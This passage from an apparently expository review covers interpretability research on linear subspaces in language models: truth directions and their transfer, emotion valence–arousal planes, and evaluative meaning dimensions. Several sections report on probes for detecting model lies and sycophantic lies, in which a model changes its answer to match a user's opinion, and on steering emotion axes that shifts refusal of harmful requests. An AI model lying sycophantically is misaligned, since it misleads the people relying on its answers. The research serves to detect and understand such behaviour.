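The plane also captured new kinds of statement reasonably well. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", or translated into German, did not produce a third large component. A classifier based on g, trained only on simple English statements, generalised to all of these. It also correctly classified 94% of 104 role-play answers as lies or truthful replies, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. However, with the plane removed, a probe trained partly on "and" statements could still classify "and" and "or"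 statements about other topics, which is some evidence of a further dimension. Bürger and colleagues therefore claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

### How the plane changes between layers

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. In later layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive direction, whose share shrank. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

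These shares imply that the angle between the two kinds of truth depends heavily on the layer. If g and q are orthogonal, the cosine between g + q and g − q is

(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖q‖²)

Using the shares of variance as estimates of the squared lengths, we get a cosine between the two directions of about −0.6 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12, and positive values after that. The directions would look opposed, unrelated or similar depending on the layer.

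Poulis and colleagues say that probes in early layers mainly capture sentence polarity. But a probe that captured only polarity would have an AUROC of 0.5 on negated statements, because true and false ones all contain "not". Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. This better fits the other interpretation, that early layers represent whether the city and country match and the model applies the negation later.

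### General and domain-specific truth

Truth directions can transfer between very different subjects. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on equations such as "37 + 15 = 52", and at layer 25 it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts generally did better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

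Transfer also has clear limits. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about whether two listed cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was only 0.57 on statements that required counting among five cities, although a probe trained on those statements reached 0.82. Truth directions also depended on the prompt. When they put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the truth directions were almost orthogonal to the ones without the question. A control with the same final token gave similar results, so the change in final token doesn't explain this.

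*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work in all domains to those that work in only one. In Llama-3.3 70B, probes transferred well among definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. They mostly failed (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to match a user's opinion. But a probe trained on all the domains together worked well on all of them.

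Ying and colleagues infer that a general direction exists even where probes fail to transfer. The negation example shows this is possible, because g works for both kinds of statement even when g + q and g − q are orthogonal. However, a successful joint probe is weak evidence for a shared representation. If truth lies along (1, 0) in one domain and (0, 1) in another, the direction (1, 1) classifies both correctly even though the two truth directions are orthogonal. A single direction will work for every domain whenever the domains' truth directions are linearly independent, as they nearly always are in thousands of dimensions. Transfer to a domain the probe was not trained on is much better evidence.

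The paper also compares two ways of predicting transfer from the angle between probes. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains. A weighted version explained 98%:

weighted cosine = (aᵀΣb) / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1, the weighted cosine is (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8. In this example, the ordinary cosine gives the same result if each weight is first multiplied by its coordinate's standard deviation, as standardisation does for probes.

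This quantity equals the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data, which largely explains why it predicts transfer so well. One probe comes from the test domain and classifies it almost perfectly, so another probe with closely matching readings will also classify it well. The result is still useful because it shows that two probes with a low ordinary cosine can measure nearly the same thing in practice.

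Chat training seems to make sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In the 70B model, probes trained on the other kinds of truth, except ethical truth, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before chat training and 0.62 after. Ying and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though something in the training could also have caused both changes.

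Interventions have not confirmed the shared truth dimensions. Bürger and colleagues left interventions for future work. Ying and colleagues steered Llama 8B while it compared correct and incorrect answers to factual questions. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer by an average of 0.05, while steering along the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, since a change of 0.05 turns an even chance into about 51%. The general direction also included information about sycophancy, which may explain why it made answers slightly worse. The two dimensions of truth predicted results on new topics and new kinds of statement, but it's unclear whether models use the general one to choose their answers. Researchers also proposed the two dimensions to explain a known failure, not because an earlier theory predicted them.

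### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence, which runs from unpleasant (sadness) to pleasant (joy), and their arousal, which runs from calm (relief) to excited (anger). In James Russell's 1980 circumplex model, emotions form a circle in the plane of these two axes. If language models represent emotions in the same way, much of the difference between their emotion directions should lie in one plane, and each emotion's position in that plane should match human ratings.

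In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in the chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main dimensions along which activations varied in neutral text.

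The first principal component of the 171 directions explained 26% of their variance and the second explained 15%. If the directions were unrelated and equally long, each component would explain about 0.6%. The first component ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and the second separated serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with rated valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with rated arousal. The researchers did not use these ratings to find the components, so the match is an independent test of the prediction.

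The other 59% of the variance lies outside the plane, and some of it distinguishes groups of related emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found interpretable clusters, such as anger, hostility and frustration, or sadness, grief and melancholy. They conclude that the directions carry information specific to each cluster as well as valence and arousal. Leaving out one of the 171 emotions would hardly change the plane, so the plane would probably still contain about 41% of the left-out emotion's squared length on average.

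Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this geometry surprising and expect a simple model of word meanings to produce something similar. The plane may therefore reflect how people write about emotions, as the co-occurrence account would predict. The geometry was fairly stable from the early-middle to the late layers, unlike the truth plane.

The emotion directions affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities and calculated an Elo score for each activity from its choices. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the reading along the emotion's direction had predicted the model's preferences before steering. But each steering vector contained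 what was specific to its emotion as well as valence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from valence.

### Testing the two axes directly

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated the valence and arousal axes in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They used about 211,000 labelled texts to compute directions for 27 emotions in Llama-3.1 8B, each relative to the same neutral texts. Sharing the neutral texts can create false overlap between the directions, but they removed the neutral average by subtracting the average direction from each one. They asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word, then used regression to find the combination of principal components that best matched each set of ratings.

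The fitted axes had correlations of 0.97 with the valence ratings and 0.87 with the arousal ratings. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because a regression of 27 ratings on ten unrelated components would typically give a correlation of about 0.6 by chance. The first principal component alone had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, which is more convincing, but no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal.

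Sun and colleagues then tested the axes on 44,728 words with human ratings. The highest correlations at any layer were 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal, so the axes accounted for about 50% of the variation in valence ratings and 5% in arousal ratings. This test supports the valence axis much more strongly than the arousal axis, though Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends more on context, which single words don't provide.

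The evidence for a circle is mixed. Sun and colleagues fitted a circle to the 27 emotions and divided their average distance from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. A perfect circle would give an infinite ratio. The ratio was 4.1 in Llama, 3.1 in Qwen3 8B and 2.8 in Qwen3 14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would also give 2.8, so the emotions in Qwen3 14B may not form a ring. Emotions can lie in a plane with valence and arousal as its axes without forming one. Co-occurrence alone can also produce a circle, as it did for the months in the toy networks.

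To test whether the axes affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues steered Llama while it answered neutral prompts. Another model then rated the answers on scales from 1 to 5:

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| High arousal | About 0 | +0.50 |
| Low arousal | About 0 | −0.16 |

Steering along each axis changed its own measure in the predicted direction, which supports the axes better than correlations alone. But the axes don't act independently, even though Sun and colleagues made them exactly orthogonal. Steering towards pleasant text raised arousal almost as much as steering towards arousal did, while steering along arousal hardly changed valence. Sun and colleagues note that people also rate strongly pleasant or unpleasant words as more arousing, so the side effect may reflect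 the meaning of the text rather than a flaw in the axes.

### Why emotional steering also changed refusal

Steering along the arousal axis also changed how often Llama and two Qwen3 models refused requests. Steering along the valence axis had less consistent effects. As a control, Sun and colleagues steered Llama along nine random directions, and its refusal rate stayed within 2 to 3 percentage points of the usual rate.

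The control rules out some kinds of general disruption, but the size of the effect is hard to judge. At the highest strength, 29 to 71% of answers under arousal steering were incoherent, so disruption may explain part of the largest changes. At one weaker setting, where fewer than 2% were incoherent, refusal of harmful requests rose or fell by about four percentage points, only slightly more than under the random directions.

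Sun and colleagues report that three of the nine random control directions lay inside the valence–arousal plane and had as little effect as the other six. This is also puzzling, because every direction in that plane mixes the two axes. A random one should usually produce much of the arousal axis's effect, unless its valence component happens to cancel it.

They suggest that the effect comes from vocabulary. Words that often begin a refusal lie in a slightly different part of the plane from words that often begin a helpful answer, so moving activations in the plane makes one group of words more likely. If this is right, the result doesn't show that refusal depends on an emotion. Vocabulary is also another possible explanation for the warnings and ethical alternatives in the experiments that rotated activations in a plane containing refusal.

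Psychology had already predicted both emotion dimensions, valence and arousal. Evidence from human ratings and steering is strong for valence but weaker for arousal. Neither paper's plane captures everything that distinguishes one emotion from another.

### Three dimensions of evaluative meaning

In the 1950s, psychologists led by Charles Osgood asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as soft–hard or ugly–beautiful. The ratings on dozens of scales could be summarised with three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Later studies found the same three dimensions in many countries.

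In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) looked for directions that represent scales of meaning in the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. They computed a direction for each of 28 scales by averaging the vector differences between ten pairs of antonyms, such as "kind" and "cruel". They then computed the cosine between each direction and the vectors of 301 words, and compared the cosines with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlation was about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

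In three Gemma 3 models, the first three principal components explained 40 to 55% of the variance in the words' readings on the 28 scales, compared with 11% if the scales were uncorrelated. This doesn't by itself show that the scales' directions overlap, because readings on orthogonal directions can also be correlated. For example, if all the words lay along the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), their readings on the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would be perfectly correlated.

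The cosines between the scales' directions are more direct evidence. In Gemma 3 12B, many were below 0.05, but a large share were substantial, with many between 0.1 and 0.3. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two directions had a correlation of 0.76 with the correlation between people's ratings on the same scales. An uneven spread of the token vectors could make unrelated directions overlap, but it would not normally reproduce the correlations in people's ratings. Most of the studies of harm and refusal lack this kind of comparison with outside data.

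The three dimensions only partly matched the prediction. The first was clearly evaluation in every Gemma model, and the third was roughly activity. The second contrasted blank with colourful and bland with savoury, so the researchers describe it as vibrancy rather than potency.

When Kozlowski and colleagues applied whitening, the transformation behind the causal inner product, the average correlation between readings and human ratings fell by about 20%. Soft–hard and kind–cruel can vary separately, since a soft thing can be cruel, so they should be orthogonal under the causal inner product. But people associate softness with kindness, and whitening removes some of that information. Orthogonal directions may be better for changing one concept at a time but worse for representing how people use it.

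### The same structure in middle layers

Token vectors are easier to study than activations, but most work on harm and refusal uses activations from middle layers. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) therefore repeated the study with activations from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B, using 32 scales and 360 words.

This time they also applied principal component analysis to the scales' directions themselves, so the covariance of the words could not have produced the result. Three components explained over 45% of the variance in the small model and over 33% in the large one, compared with 9% for orthogonal directions. The directions therefore overlap much more than they would by chance in an evenly spread space. But a three-dimensional summary would still lose more than half of the variance among the scales' directions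 in both models.

They compared the three-dimensional subspaces from the model and the survey using canonical correlations, which are analogous to the cosines of principal angles, and all three were high. The first component corresponded to evaluation in both, but the second and third matched poorly when compared one at a time. This can happen because two sets of axes can span the same subspace but point in different directions within it. The mismatch between potency and vibrancy in the earlier study is therefore weaker evidence against a shared subspace than it seems.

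### Side effects that follow the cosine

Overlapping directions don't necessarily interfere, because later layers can correct for the overlap. If they don't correct for it, steering along one direction should affect the other in proportion to their cosine similarity.

In the 2025 study, Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector of a word such as "winter" along one scale, then asked the model which of two antonyms from a second scale it associated with the word. The side effects on the second scale increased with the cosine between the two scales. In the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of scales. The larger models showed the same pattern with smaller effects.

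The 2026 study found the same relation in middle layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed only the tokens of the word in question, so steering could not directly push the model towards one answer at the last token. The many nearly orthogonal pairs of scales also serve as a control, because equally strong steering along one scale changed the other very little. General disruption would not produce side effects whose direction and size both follow the cosine between the two scales.

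The side effects were much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but steering also had a much weaker effect on the intended scale. The smaller side effects therefore don't show that the larger model keeps its concepts more separate. A better comparison divides the side effect by the intended effect, as in the cross-effect table. Side effects can also look small because of how the answer is measured. In Qwen3 1.7B, many seemed close to zero because the model's probabilities were already near 0 or 1. This clustering at zero disappeared when Kozlowski and Boutyline measured changes in logits, the scores from which the model computes probabilities.

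These interventions show that the overlap has effects, but not exactly how it produces them. The model could either read both scales from a shared component of the activation, or first represent "winter" as more beautiful and then infer in later layers that beautiful things tend to be kind. Removing the part of the steering vector that lies along the second scale would help distinguish these explanations, because the side effect should largely disappear in the first case and persist in the second.

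Evaluative meaning has the best combination of evidence of the three families: a prediction from psychology, an independent survey, and interventions whose side effects follow the geometry. It has not yet been tested on held-out scales.
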